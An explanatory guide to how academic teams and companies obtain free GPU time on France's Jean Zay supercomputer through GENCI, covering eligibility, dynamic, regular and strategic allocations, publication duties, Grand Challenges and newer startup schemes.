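# How researchers and startups obtain compute on Jean Zay through GENCI allocations

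## What are GENCI and Jean Zay, and who may use the machine for free?

GENCI (Grand équipement national de calcul intensif) is the public company that pays for France's national supercomputers and allocates time on them. Jean Zay is its main machine for artificial intelligence. Academic researchers can use it for free, and so can companies, from startups to large industrial groups, as long as they do open research, by which GENCI means work whose results they publish.

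GENCI, a company founded in 2007, has five owners. The state, through the research ministry, holds 49 per cent. The atomic energy commission CEA and the national research centre CNRS hold 20 per cent each, the universities 10 per cent and the computer science institute Inria 1 per cent. GENCI's budget is €23 million a year, according to *Le calcul au service de la connaissance*, a slide deck for users (Lechantre, 2025). That figure excludes supplementary money for AI and quantum computing (GENCI, 2023).

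GENCI, which had 23 staff in 2025, has three of its associates run the machines. The CNRS runs Jean Zay at IDRIS, its computing centre in Orsay, south of Paris; the CEA runs Joliot-Curie at Bruyères-le-Châtel; and the universities run Adastra in Montpellier. These machines are larger than those at the regional centres, which have fewer than 500 graphics processors (GPUs) each, and smaller than the largest European systems, which have more than 10,000.

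### The machine and its unit of account

In March 2018 the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, gave the French government a report on national AI strategy that recommended a supercomputer for AI research. Jean Zay, named after a 1930s education minister, started up in 2019 to run both numerical simulations and AI. Dynamic access began as a scheme for AI on Jean Zay. It provides a small one-year allocation that the centre's director can grant without a full expert review. GENCI's *New allocation campaign* (2022) announced the scheme's extension to every scientific field and all three centres.

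The machine has grown through several extensions since then. The fourth, with 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors, quadrupled its peak power to about 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). According to GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025, published in June 2026, this extension was inaugurated in May 2025 and became fully operational in December. The oldest parts of the machine date from 2019, and Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS, writes in the same report that preparing their replacement is now essential, in a "highly uncertain budgetary context".

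Users apply for time on a partition, that is, a part of the machine with one type of processor. Jean Zay has three partitions with GPUs:

| Partition | Processors | Memory per processor | Peak power | Peak per processor | GENCI coefficient, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1,832 | 16 or 32 GB | 15.5 petaflops | 8.5 teraflops | 1 |
| A100 | 416 | 80 GB | 8.2 petaflops | 19.7 teraflops | 2 |
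| H100 | 1,456 | 80 GB | 99.9 petaflops | 68.6 teraflops | none yet |

So the H100 partition accounts for about four fifths of the machine's peak power. Another partition has 28,800 conventional processor cores and is mostly of interest for simulation. Since autumn 2025, IDRIS has also hosted Dalia, a small separate computer with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

The coefficients in the last column convert GPU hours into normalised GPU hours, each worth one hour on a V100. A GPU hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so a job that occupies eight A100s for a day uses 192 GPU hours. At a coefficient of 2, the same job counts as 384 normalised hours. GENCI normalises the hours because a faster chip does more work in an hour. It uses the conversion to compare machines, move projects between partitions, and estimate costs and carbon footprints. It does not convert between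 GPUs and conventional processors, which it considers too different to compare.

The coefficients are based on experience when each machine enters production, and they are lower than the ratios of peak speeds. An A100 has 2.3 times the peak speed of a V100 but counts as two V100s. The AMD processors in Adastra have about six times the peak speed of a V100 but count as four. GENCI's May 2023 table predates the H100 partition and has no coefficient for it. An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a V100, so its coefficient should be below eight if the pattern holds, but this is a guess from hardware figures and too uncertain to use for budgeting.

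GENCI calculates a notional price for free hours by dividing the full costs of its machines by the hours available. At the end of 2022, the price before tax was 36 cents for a V100 hour and 72 cents for an A100 hour. An allocation of 50,000 normalised hours, the ceiling for dynamic access, was worth €18,000.

### Who may apply

The formal conditions are in version 1.15 of GENCI's access rules, dated 17 May 2023, which GENCI still links to from its page for companies. The annual report of June 2026 summarizes the main terms, with a few differences that are relevant below.

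Anyone whose work belongs to a public mission of research or higher education is eligible. This includes staff at universities, foundations, institutes, and scientific institutions such as the CNRS and Inria. Public industrial and commercial bodies, such as the CEA, are also eligible, but only for their publicly funded research.

Companies of any size, French or foreign, are eligible if they do research and development in France and publish their results. According to the 2026 report, they must also have a SIRET number, the identifier that France gives to each business establishment. A foreign firm can therefore apply only if it has an establishment in France, such as a laboratory in Paris.

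Each project has a leader, who submits the request and is responsible for everyone who uses the hours. Under the 2023 rules, the leader must be a permanent member of a research organisation, a postdoctoral researcher or an engineer (including one on a fixed-term contract). The only exception is dynamic access under CT10, the expert panel (thematic committee) for AI, where the leader may also be a doctoral student or a Master 2 (fifth-year university) student on a laboratory internship.

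It is less clear whether that exception still applies only to AI. GENCI (2024) kept the restriction in its April slides, but the 2026 report lists doctoral and Master 2 students as eligible for dynamic access without mentioning a field. This may be a change of policy or just simpler wording. A doctoral student in machine learning qualifies on either reading, but one in chemistry would do well to ask GENCI first. Students still cannot lead projects under regular access, the larger kind of one-year allocation.

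Foreign collaborators can use the machine if their laboratory participates in a project with a French research organisation, for instance a project funded by the French research agency ANR or a European programme. But the rules also require users to log in from French territory. The centre can make exceptions, though GENCI's example is a French researcher temporarily abroad, which is not quite the same as a partner who lives and works abroad. Such a partner is eligible but needs the centre's agreement to connect. Otherwise, a colleague in France has to run the jobs.

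### Accounts, security and health data

Each member of a successful project, including the leader, must still request an individual account. Requests for both hours and accounts go through the web portal eDARI (Silva-Cuevas, 2025, *IDRIS / Jean Zay*). According to IGE's *IDRIS*, a guide for members of a Grenoble geoscience laboratory, the account form asks for the internet addresses from which the user will connect, and both the laboratory's management and its IT department have to approve it.

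The computing centre then decides on each account. It may ask for an opinion from the senior defence and security official at the research ministry, under France's regime for protecting scientific and technical knowledge that other states or groups might misuse. The rules set no time limit for that opinion, so a team that depends on a particular person is safer requesting that person's account early.

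The centre also checks afterwards that the users and their work match the application. If they do not, its director suspends access and informs the user's employer and GENCI. GENCI then asks for an explanation within five working days. An unsatisfactory answer leads to a one-month freeze, during which the user can appeal. If there is no answer, the centre permanently closes the account and erases the data. In serious cases, GENCI may cancel the whole allocation and refer the matter to the security or judicial authorities.

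Personal data are allowed if the user collected and processes them lawfully. French law allows only certified providers to host health data from prevention, diagnosis or care, and none of the three national centres was certified when GENCI wrote its 2023 rules. They were still uncertified in October 2025, when Lechantre explained that they accept health data only if the data were collected solely for research and have been pseudonymised, meaning that codes replace the direct identifiers. The applicant fills in a questionnaire on eDARI, naming the organisation legally responsible for the data and its data protection officer.

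A hospital's ordinary patient records are therefore not allowed on Jean Zay, even for research. Medical AI projects can still use the machine, as the company Gleamer did to train models on millions of X-ray images from clinics. Such work depends on how the team prepared the data before upload, since fully anonymous images are no longer personal data in law. Montpellier may offer a certified alternative. CINES's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes a plan for a separate secure room beside Adastra, due in 2026, with the city's university hospital and the medical research institute Inserm as partners. This would not change the rules for Jean Zay.

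### What users owe, and what counts as publication

In return for the hours, the 2023 rules lay these duties on the project leader:

- to publish the results;
- to file an activity report at renewal, or within six months of the end of the allocation if there is no renewal;
- to list all resulting publications in that report and enter their permanent links (DOIs) on eDARI;
- to print a set acknowledgement in each paper, naming GENCI, the centre, the partition and the allocation number.

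The leader also has to accept that GENCI will publish their name and laboratory, the project's title and summary, the software, and the hours on each machine. GENCI has promised its supervising authorities a public list of projects, and the rules notify applicants of this without offering an opt-out. A startup that takes an allocation therefore can't hide from competitors what it is training or how many hours it has been given.

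The acknowledgement makes allocations traceable too. The startup pyannoteAI, whose software works out who is speaking in a recording, lists three allocation numbers in its article for the annual report, and their prefixes show that it has held dynamic, regular and strategic allocations. (The strategic kind is a very large, short grant on the H100 partition.)

The publication requirement, as worded, demands rather little. The 2023 rules require that results "donnent lieu à publication" (lead to publication), but they set no deadline, name no type of journal and do not mention peer review. The 2026 report is somewhat firmer and calls for one or more publications at the end of the allocation period. No clause obliges anyone to release model weights, source code or training data. GENCI's page for companies describes open science as the dissemination of "research publications and data", but this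 is an ideal with no matching obligation. Veynante (2025), a CNRS representative on GENCI's council, puts only the word "publications" in brackets to explain the open science duty.

A company can therefore train a model on Jean Zay, publish a paper on the method and the scores, and keep the weights. Some companies release more. Dragon LLM, a startup that adapts language models to finance, published a technical report and five models under licences that allow free use for research. pyannoteAI trained two models on the machine: Community-1, which anyone can download, and Precision-2, which it sells. The annual report presents both companies as success stories, so GENCI evidently considers what they did to be within the rules.

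Enforcement is also less strict than the wording suggests. Failing to submit an activity report blocks any further request, but there is no separate stated penalty for not publishing. The missing publication will still show in the report GENCI requires before renewing a project.

Even small dynamic allocations currently carry a duty to publish, although some laboratory guides tell newcomers otherwise. GENCI's 2023 rules state the duty in the general conditions, before distinguishing the types of access, and require an activity report for all of them. Lechantre's slides of October 2025 introduce both types and then state the duty once for both. The 2026 report makes no exception either.

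If the guides are wrong, it may be because GENCI also offers dynamic access for moving a program onto a new machine or tuning it, and a few thousand hours of such work may not produce anything worth publishing. A director may well be lenient in such cases, but applicants can't count on it.

### Public hours, private products

If a company only has to publish a paper in return for free computing time, critics could object that taxpayers are paying for the processors and electricity it uses to train a model it then sells. Rivals that rent from a commercial cloud get no such help. Demand for Jean Zay also far exceeds its capacity, so giving hours to a company leaves fewer for university groups.

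An allocation's value can be significant for a young firm, though it is small compared with the cost of the largest models. Dragon LLM's project used 10,000 V100 hours and 50,000 A100 hours, worth about €40,000 at GENCI's 2022 prices, plus 50,000 hours on the H100 partition, which that price list did not cover. Prices have not changed much since. Lechantre values the 6.1 million GPU hours that theoretical physics projects used in 2024 at about €2.5 million, or about 40 cents an hour.

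Under the 2023 rules, no third party may exploit GENCI's resources for commercial purposes. This most naturally means that nobody may resell computing time. The rule comes at the end of the paragraph on public industrial bodies, and it protects the resources themselves, meaning the hours and the storage. If it also covered products that grow out of the research, pyannoteAI could hardly be one of GENCI's showcases. Oddly, a body like the CEA has to keep its commercial activity off the machine, while a private company only has to publish.

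GENCI justifies including companies partly on economic grounds. On its page for companies, it argues that firms increasingly need to master simulation to stay competitive and survive, and one of its stated missions is to help small and medium-sized firms adopt high-performance computing and AI. In return for free access, companies must publish their results, so at least the knowledge becomes public.

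The other part of the case is sovereignty, which here means having French suppliers for tools the state depends on. GENCI's main example is pyannoteAI, a company that grew out of ten years of academic research, including at the CNRS. It maintains a widely used open-source library, and the government's digital directorate has chosen its models for the civil service's software. Co-founder Hervé Bredin says the company could not have run its decisive experiments without Jean Zay.

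That is a good example, but it comes from a beneficiary, in the annual report of the body that granted the hours, and a startup with an open library and a public-sector customer is about the easiest case to defend. Bredin's remark can also be used against free access, because the more a company needed the free hours, the larger the subsidy it received. The argument for free access is much weaker for a firm that publishes one thin paper and keeps everything else. The rules don't distinguish between the two, so any such judgement falls to the people who assess the applications. In 2025, only 14 per cent of applications came from industry, including 9 per cent directly from private entities such as startups.

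A paid route for confidential work would relieve some of the tension, since firms that did not want to publish could buy computing time. France tried to build one through CLUSSTER, a public-private sovereign cloud project that paired the Dalia machine with a portal meant for both open and confidential research. IDRIS installed Dalia outside its restricted-access zone. The project ended in December 2025. None of the private partners wanted to market the portal, and GENCI does not expect it to open in 2026 for either kind of research.

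## How do dynamic and regular applications work?

Every application for time on Jean Zay starts with the same form on eDARI. The number of hours requested determines whether the application is for dynamic or regular access. The director of the computing centre alone decides on dynamic applications, and the process takes days or weeks. Committees review regular applications twice a year, so a team that just misses the February deadline waits almost nine months for its hours.

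### The form

The project leader creates a personal account on eDARI, then describes the project, the software and the hours needed on each partition. The head of the laboratory has to approve the request. Under GENCI's access rules of May 2023, staff of the CNRS and Inria and members of CNRS laboratories can get this approval through an emailed link, while others, presumably including startups, need a signature on paper. In a guide for users at the climate institute IPSL, Lam (2021) advises warning the head of the laboratory beforehand, because an unsigned request stalls.

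Applicants have to justify the hours they request. jean-zay-doc's *Jean-Zay administrative procedures*, an undated guide by users of the machine, suggests calculating the total by multiplying the hours needed per month by the number of months. It also recommends describing a typical experiment, including the type of data, the model, and how many GPUs each run uses and why. Earlier publications also help an application.

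### The dividing line

A request is dynamic if it asks for at most 50,000 normalised GPU hours and at most 500,000 CPU core hours (a core hour is one core of a conventional processor used for one hour). A request that exceeds either limit is regular. Running between five and six V100s, or nearly three A100s, for a full year would use 50,000 normalised hours.

The limits apply to the total across all partitions. According to IP Paris' *GENCI national clusters*, a help page for researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, they also apply across the three national centres, so a team can't stay under them by requesting half its hours on Adastra. According to Lechantre's slides of October 2025, each person can have at most two dynamic allocations, which must be for different subjects, so splitting a project in two doesn't work either.

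GENCI's 2025 annual report, in both its French edition (*Rapport d'activités*) and its English edition (*Annual report 2025*), puts the CPU threshold for regular access at 50 million core hours. This is almost certainly a mistake, since it is a hundred times the 500,000 given in the 2023 rules, in GENCI's call for projects *#HPC #IA #HPDA Allocations A 16 et 15 complémentaire* (2024), and in Lechantre's slides.

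Other figures in the annual report also suggest that the threshold is not 50 million. The thematic committee for biology and health assessed 28 projects in the two regular calls of 2025 and allocated 83 million hours in total, or about 3 million per project. If the threshold were 50 million, hardly any of those projects would have needed regular access. The error may come from the 2023 rules, in which GENCI points projects above 50 million core hours or 500,000 GPU hours towards EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme.

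The GPU threshold is 50,000 hours in all of these documents, including the June 2026 report. The published coefficients don't cover the H100 partition, but a team can enter its H100 hours in the application form and see which route the form assigns.

### Dynamic access

The call for dynamic access is open all year. The centre's director judges the scientific and technical quality of the request and can ask an expert from the relevant thematic committee for an opinion. Lechantre allows a few days for each of these steps. In *Nouvelle offre de services pour l'hébergement de moyens informatiques*, a presentation of IDRIS's services, Lavallée (2024) also promises access within a few days, but GENCI's rules allow up to a few weeks. A successful project has one year to use its hours.

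Teams can use dynamic access for full research runs, or to port and tune programs with help available from the centre's support staff. GENCI asks them to request only what they need, which for a simple test might be 20,000 core hours. Requests for prototype machines can't exceed 5,000 core hours. The rules contain no appeal process for requests that a director refuses, but applicants can presumably revise and resubmit them without waiting for a new call.

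The scheme dates back to at least September 2019, when a notice about dynamic access for AI researchers appeared in the news listings in LaLIST's *infrastructure-de-calcul* (2024). It was much smaller then. In late 2021, according to Lam, AI researchers could get up to 10,000 GPU hours, on no more than 48 GPUs at once, without having their request assessed. They also didn't have to publish at that level, which probably explains why some laboratory guides give outdated advice on publication. Other fields had "preparatory" access, a six-month grant of less than 1,000 GPU hours and 50,000 CPU hours.

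GENCI extended dynamic access beyond AI on 10 January 2022, with the thresholds that still apply today. The 2023 rules no longer include preparatory access, and dynamic access now covers the same need. Some guides are out of date. For example, jean-zay-doc still describes an AI-only route with the old 10,000-hour limit, though its practical tips can be useful.

### Regular access

Applicants can submit a regular request at any time, but GENCI assesses them only twice a year. Each call distributes half of the year's computing time, and each project has a year to use its share. GENCI gives even numbers to calls that start in May and odd numbers to those that start in November.

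| Step | A20 | A21 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | early February 2026 | late August 2026 |
| Expert review | February–March | September–October |
| Allocation committee | April | October |
| Period for using the hours | May 2026–April 2027 | November 2026–October 2027 |

The months in this table follow the pattern in the 2023 rules. GENCI's *Newsletter numéro 4* (July 2026) confirms that GENCI has awarded the A20 hours. The exact closing date for each call is on eDARI's home page and varies by year. It was 14 February in 2022 and 7 February in 2024. If the pattern holds, the next call, A22, should close in early February 2027.

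A regular request passes through three committees:

- One of the 11 thematic committees, which have about 120 experts between them, assesses the science and the technical case and proposes a number of hours. For requests above 4 million hours, the computing centre joins the technical assessment. This stage takes about a month.
- The evaluation committee brings together the chairs of the thematic committees and GENCI's operations team, under Marjorie Bertolus of the CEA. It compares projects across fields and proposes allocations.
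- The allocation committee, which GENCI's chief executive chairs, settles the final numbers according to what the machines can provide. Its members include the directors of the computing centres.

The thematic chairs are full members of the evaluation committee but only guests at the allocation committee, and the centre directors have the reverse roles. In effect, scientists rank the projects first, and then the people who run the machines fit them into the available hours. A good project can therefore get less than its applicants requested only because a partition is full.

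GENCI notifies applicants about a week before the allocation period starts. Rejected applicants have 21 days from notification to appeal by letter to GENCI's chief executive. GENCI considers only appeals that make a scientific case or point out an obvious error. If the appeal is admissible, the chief executive sends the project back to the allocation committee, whose second decision is final. The chief executive also chairs that committee, so the review isn't independent. The appeal process runs past the start of the allocation period, so even applicants who win are likely to start late.

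GENCI's rules list Philippe Lavocat, then its chief executive, as the contact for appeals, but Mickaël Krajecki succeeded him in February 2026. Until then, Krajecki chaired CT10, the AI committee, which Olivier Cappé now chairs.

Changes to the machines can also disrupt the calendar. In January 2024, while preparing Jean Zay for its H100 extension, GENCI warned that it would sharply cut the hours on all its existing partitions for the May call. It planned to transfer requests to the new processors or other centres.

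### Accounts

Users can request individual accounts only after their project receives its hours because, as IGE's guide explains, a new account must belong to a project that already has an allocation. Only one member of a team has to apply for hours. The others ask to join the project on eDARI, and the leader accepts them. One account can serve several projects.

Lam and jean-zay-doc both say the whole procedure for small AI projects takes about three weeks. This is consistent with a decision on the hours in a few days, because signatures and accounts take up much of the time. Lam says the procedure can take several months for people who aren't French. According to jean-zay-doc, some users face security checks that take one to two months, and two months is the legal maximum. For these checks, users supply a project description and a CV that accounts for every gap since their last degree,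 even a month without work. These timings are only a rough guide because they come from users' experience under the older scheme.

The delay matters more for regular access because the one-year period starts on a fixed date. If a team gets its notification in late April and a new doctoral student needs a two-month check, the student may not run a first job until late June or July.

### Waiting, renewing and asking for more

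GENCI lets teams applying for a regular allocation request transitional dynamic access to use while they wait. They ask for it at the end of the form, and the centre's director assesses it like any other dynamic request. The transitional access ends when the regular allocation begins. If the committees reject the regular request, the transitional access becomes an ordinary dynamic allocation and runs for a full year from its original start date. It probably also helps with accounts, since new users can attach themselves to an approved project before the regular allocation begins.

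All allocations last one year, and unused hours don't carry over. To continue a project, its leader files an activity report and renews it. A regular project from the A20 call can renew in A22 at the earliest. If it skips a call, it can still renew within two years, but it moves to the other half of the calendar. Dynamic projects can request renewal from two months before they end. A project can switch between the two routes at renewal, depending on how many hours it requests. A dynamic project that grows into a regular one can keep working through transitional access if it stays on the same machines and partitions.

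Regular projects can also request a supplement halfway through their year. They apply in the next call, go through the same committees and use the extra hours in their last six months. The supplement can be as large as the original allocation, and GENCI reserves a quarter of each call's resources for these requests. It is meant for teams that underestimated their needs, and for those that received less than they asked for because hours were short or the assessment was unfavourable. The second group can thus try again without a formal appeal. The reserve isn't guaranteed, however, and GENCI announced in January 2024 that there would be no extra hours while Jean Zay was being prepared for its extension.

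Both kinds of project can request a small top-up at any time once they have used up their hours. GENCI expects these requests to be exceptional and to amount to a few per cent of the original allocation, enough to finish a calculation. The centre's director can approve them directly if the machine has spare capacity. A dynamic project's total, including top-ups, must stay below the regular threshold. Neither supplements nor top-ups extend the project's end date.

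### Using the hours

An allocation sets how many hours a project can use, but its jobs still have to queue. The centres give each project a priority based on the size of its allocation and its recent use. Past use loses half its weight every 14 days, so an hour used four weeks ago counts a quarter as much as one used today.

A team that runs a large burst of jobs loses priority in the queue but regains it within a month or two. In the meantime, its jobs can still run if the machine has idle processors. Steady use keeps a team's priority more stable, so the system suits long simulations better than AI projects that do little for months and then train intensively before a conference deadline. Such a project starts training with high priority, but its priority falls as the training goes on.

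Projects can use up to 125 per cent of their allocation, but the extra 25 per cent is available only when the machine is underused. Once a project passes the ceiling, the centre blocks all its members from submitting jobs. If a machine failure destroys a substantial amount of work, users can ask the centre to credit the lost hours back.

GENCI also wants teams to return hours they won't need, because the centre can't give reserved hours to anyone else. The rules give the example of a project with 12 million hours that has used only 4 million after six months. At an even pace it would have used 6 million, so 2 million hours have already been wasted. If it expects to use another 4 million in the second half, it can return 2 million, which the director can give to other projects as top-ups or dynamic allocations. Asking for far too many hours is risky even though they are free. Lechantre warns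 that a team that neither returns its unused hours in time nor explains why it didn't use them will have trouble at renewal.

### A worked application

Suppose a team wants 20,000 GPU hours on Jean Zay's A100 partition to train an image model. Each A100 hour counts as two normalised hours, so the team requests 40,000 normalised hours through the dynamic route. If it applies in mid-March, the director will probably decide by early April. Once approved, the team can start almost at once if everyone already has an account. The allocation would keep one of the partition's eight-GPU nodes busy for 104 days. It is worth €14,400 at GENCI's end-2022 rate of €0.72 per A100 hour, though the team pays nothing.

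If the team instead wants 30,000 A100 hours, which is 50% more and worth €21,600, the request comes to 60,000 normalised hours and takes the regular route. In mid-March, the team has already missed the February deadline. It can submit the form straight away, but the experts won't review it until September and the hours won't start until November, seven and a half months after the team applies.

Transitional access would let the team begin in April. However, the rules describe the wait it covers as a few months, "6 max", and the gap from March to November is longer. They also say the access lasts until the regular allocation starts, so the six months may just be a loose description. The team should check with GENCI before relying on this access.

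The team might do better to request 25,000 A100 hours, which come to exactly 50,000 normalised hours and still qualify as dynamic. It would give up a sixth of the hours it wanted but avoid the committees. The 125 per cent ceiling could let it use up to 31,250 hours, more than it originally wanted, but only if the partition had enough quiet periods, and it would be unwise to plan on that. If the project then needed to grow, the timing would be tight, because with an allocation ending in early April the team could request a renewal only from early February, about when the regular call closes. If it met that deadline, it could use transitional access to keep working until the new allocation started in May.

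## How do startups and large AI projects obtain much more time?

Most startups on Jean Zay get their hours through dynamic and regular access. But training a large AI model can take several hundred thousand H100 hours within a few months, and a one-year allocation is poorly suited to that. GENCI provides that much time at once through Grand Challenges, which it runs when it tests a new machine or extension, and, since 2025, through strategic allocations on the H100 partition for projects it considers important for France.

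GENCI has also added three schemes for startups since 2025: a service called AI Factory France, a programme with the chip maker Nvidia and a partnership with the cloud company Scaleway. These mostly guide applicants or offer machines other than Jean Zay. A company that wants time on Jean Zay still needs an allocation from GENCI.

### Grand Challenges

Since 2008, GENCI has started every new machine with a few very demanding projects, which show whether it stays stable under extreme load. A supercomputer can pass small tests and still fail when hundreds of its processors work on one job for days. This running-in period lasts three and a half months, according to *Grand Challenges*, GENCI's web page about past rounds.

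GENCI picks projects for their scientific or social importance and for their ability to push the machine to its limits. The chosen teams can use up to the whole machine while hardly anyone else is competing for it (GENCI, 2024). On the H100 extension, they also had close help from IDRIS, Nvidia and the manufacturer, Eviden. In return, they accept that the machine may be unstable. If one processor fails in a training run that uses hundreds, the run usually stops, and the team has to restart it from the last saved copy of the model. The period is also short, so teams need to have their data and code ready when it starts.

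Eviden won the contract for the H100 extension in March 2024 and installed it in four months. According to GENCI's November 2024 press release, *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay*, 13 Grand Challenges started in July and had exclusive use of the entire extension for three months, until other AI teams got access in early October. Companies led nine of the projects: Hugging Face, H Company, Owkin, Bioptimus, Linagora, Pleias, Zaion, Valeo and Qubit Pharmaceuticals. The CNRS, Inria, Sorbonne University and the University of Lorraine led the other four.

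In its annual report for 2025, however, GENCI counts only ten projects and describes nine. Hugging Face, H Company and Owkin are missing from this later account, which probably explains the drop from 13 to ten. Owkin, at least, had started its project by late 2024, when it was training models for analysing tissue images on more than 64 H100s, and CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer* also describes the project. GENCI may have counted only the teams that delivered a final write-up, but it hasn't explained the change.

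The hours don't quite fit the dates either. GENCI says the ten projects used more than 3.8 million H100 hours, but the 1,456 processors could supply only about 3.2 million in three months, even running nonstop. Supplying 3.8 million would take the entire partition 109 days. Some projects must therefore have continued after October, when the partition opened to others, and GENCI's November press release describes several of them as still in training.

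Three of the company projects give an idea of what came out of the round:

- Linagora, a French open-source software company, trained Lucie-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It used 512 H100s over three months, just over a third of the partition. Linagora worked with a consortium called OpenLLM-France, used open and traceable data, and aimed first at educational material in French. GENCI describes the model as open source.
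- Pleias used far fewer processors, 48 or a few more at a time, to train a model with 3 billion parameters for the French administration. In its 2025 report GENCI lists the result as Pleias 1.0, a family of language models whose training data came only from Common Corpus, an open collection.
- Bioptimus made H-optimus-1, which analyses microscope images of tissue. The model learned from 2 billion images and, according to GENCI, outperforms earlier ones on 23 biomedical tasks.

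GENCI doesn't give the terms on which Pleias and Bioptimus released their models, and its rules don't require companies to release them.

Academic teams also used very large amounts of time. An Inria group used 404,000 H100 hours to build DynaRepo, a public database of simulated molecular movements, and an AI model based on it. A group at the University of Lorraine used more than 400,000 hours to study how mutations affect ion channels, the electrical gates of nerve cells, according to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*.

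Large one-off grants on Jean Zay predate the H100 extension. In 2022 the international research collaboration BigScience used one to train BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Lucie-7B.

A startup can't plan its year around a Grand Challenge, because the timing depends on when GENCI buys machines. There is no date yet for replacing Jean Zay's oldest partitions, so if GENCI keeps to its usual practice, the next Grand Challenges will be on other machines. GENCI planned to extend Adastra in 2026, from 112 MI300 processors to 448, and expects Alice Recoque, a much larger European machine near Paris, to enter service at the end of 2027.

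### Strategic allocations

Strategic allocations are recent and provide time on a similar scale without the wait for new hardware. In October 2024, a presentation to users reported that GENCI was still considering them as a way to build large foundation models (Proux, 2024, *Actualités GENCI (IA/Quantique/HPC) France et Europe*), which are general models that people can adapt to many tasks.

A strategic allocation gives a project several hundred thousand GPU hours on the H100 partition over two or three months. Academic and industrial teams can both apply. The project must be able to strengthen national sovereignty and serve a strategic interest of France, and the team must show the scientific, economic and social stakes. GENCI hasn't published more exact criteria, such as a scoring scheme or a minimum number of hours.

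The applicant first contacts GENCI, which checks whether the project meets the conditions. The applicant then files the request on eDARI, and a strategic committee has to approve it.

The short period matters as much as the number of hours. A startup that needs 300,000 H100 hours to train a model would use an average of 34 processors day and night over the year of a regular allocation. Over three months, it would use about 137, or nearly a tenth of the partition. A regular project can try to use its hours quickly, but it loses priority in the queue as it does so. Mickaël Krajecki, who chaired the AI committee during the trial, calls the new allocations a "sprint" mode. GENCI doesn't explain how IDRIS schedules these jobs, though they presumably need some protection from the normal queue.

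For the 2025 trial, GENCI picked six of the regular applications that asked for exceptional amounts of computing time and offered them the new kind of allocation, without issuing a call. Its annual report names two of the six, pyannoteAI and Linagora. Linagora's project was a sequel to Lucie. The company again worked within OpenLLM-France, alongside the CEA and the CNRS, and trained three language models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters on French and European texts.

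By June 2026 teams could apply directly, but it is still unclear who judges their applications. GENCI names the members of its council and four other bodies in its annual report, but the committee for strategic allocations isn't one of them. One of the four, the strategic orientation committee for investments, has a similar name, but it advises GENCI on its investment plans, and GENCI doesn't connect it with allocations. GENCI also doesn't give closing dates, the number of grants it intends to make or a way to appeal.

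This is a weakness in the scheme. Regular applicants know which panel will read their proposal and who chairs it. National interest is a more political criterion than scientific merit, so outsiders have more reason to want to know who applies it. The problem was smaller during the trial, because the six projects came from the regular calls and GENCI's experts had presumably already reviewed them. GENCI's publications don't make clear whether those experts also review direct applications.

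### How pyannoteAI combined three allocations

The speech startup pyannoteAI has used all the main routes except Grand Challenges. Its acknowledgement in the annual report lists these allocation numbers:

| Number | Type | What the number suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-AD011014274R2 | Dynamic | Probably renewed twice |
| 2024-A0181016176 | Regular | Probably from call A18, with hours from May 2025 |
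| 2024-AS011016439 | Strategic | Probably filed after the regular request |

GENCI doesn't publish a key to these numbers, so the last column is partly guesswork. If the final digits follow the order in which applications arrived, the company started with dynamic access, then made a regular request, and received the strategic allocation last. That order matches GENCI's account of how it chose the trial projects.

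This order makes sense for other startups too. A centre's director can approve a small allocation quickly. The company can then use its first experiments to estimate realistically how many hours it will need, and include the results when it applies for a larger allocation, such as several hundred thousand hours.

GENCI hasn't published the size of pyannoteAI's strategic allocation. The company's article mentions only "thousands" of GPU hours for training its latest models, which is far below the usual size of a strategic allocation. The figure may leave out the many experiments with different model designs and training data that the company credits for its models' accuracy, or the wording may just be loose.

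Telling speakers apart is a much narrower task than a general language model performs, so the company's selection suggests that a project can count as strategic without involving a giant model. The government plans to use the software to transcribe meetings in its own video-conferencing tool, which was probably a major reason for the selection.

### LightOn's 800,000 hours

LightOn, a Paris startup that sells generative AI to businesses and public bodies, is a clearer example of how much free computing time a company can obtain. In 2025, it trained a system called Scribe on the H100 partition. GENCI puts the training at 800,000 H100 hours, equivalent to using the whole partition for about 23 days.

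Even at GENCI's 2022 rate for the slower A100, the time would be worth €576,000. LightOn was already a public company by then, having listed in late 2024. It has since built Scribe into Paradigm, the platform it sells, which staff of the Île-de-France region use to help summarise meeting records and administrative reports.

GENCI doesn't specify which route LightOn used. Requena (2025), in *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale*, lists it among the companies with regular access, but its project could also have been one of the four unnamed ones in the strategic trial. The 800,000-hour figure is also uncertain, because in the same document GENCI puts all companies' use of the H100 partition at around 630,000 hours a year, less than LightOn's total alone. The 800,000 hours might have been granted rather than used, but GENCI presents them as the time the training took.

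### Startup schemes added since 2025

The newer schemes overlap, and their announcements can give the impression that each has its own supply of Jean Zay hours. They differ mainly in what they add to GENCI's existing allocations:

| Scheme | What it offers | Jean Zay hours? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factory France | Advice, training, data services and a common entry point to public and private machines | Through GENCI's existing allocations |
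| Nvidia programme | Nvidia's tools and engineers, plus access to public machines with Nvidia processors | Yes, for open research, apparently through GENCI's allocations |
| Scaleway partnership | Private cloud processors and easier transfers between public and private machines | No |

AI Factory France is the French part of a European network of AI support centres. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the European programme, selected it in March 2025, and GENCI coordinates it with Inria. It has a budget of €30 million over three years. GENCI opened the AI Factory's online portal to everyone in June 2026. According to EuroHPC JU, account managers will match companies with services, and the available machines will cover work from research to commercial use.

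For Jean Zay, AI Factory access has so far meant GENCI's ordinary routes under the AI Factory label. In October 2025, Requena reported the AI Factory's computing access results as 592 dynamic AI projects (81 from industry) and 81 regular ones (28 from industry). The portal can help a startup find the right form or a suitable expert, but the centre's director or the committees still allocate the hours.

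The AI Factory also offers Dalia, the Blackwell machine at IDRIS. GENCI (2025) presents it as a complement to Jean Zay for training models, running them on live data from scientific instruments, and teaching. GENCI says its processors are up to 30 times faster for running trained models and 2.5 times faster for training, presumably compared with the previous generation. Users request time on Dalia through eDARI too, but the machine is too small for the largest training runs.

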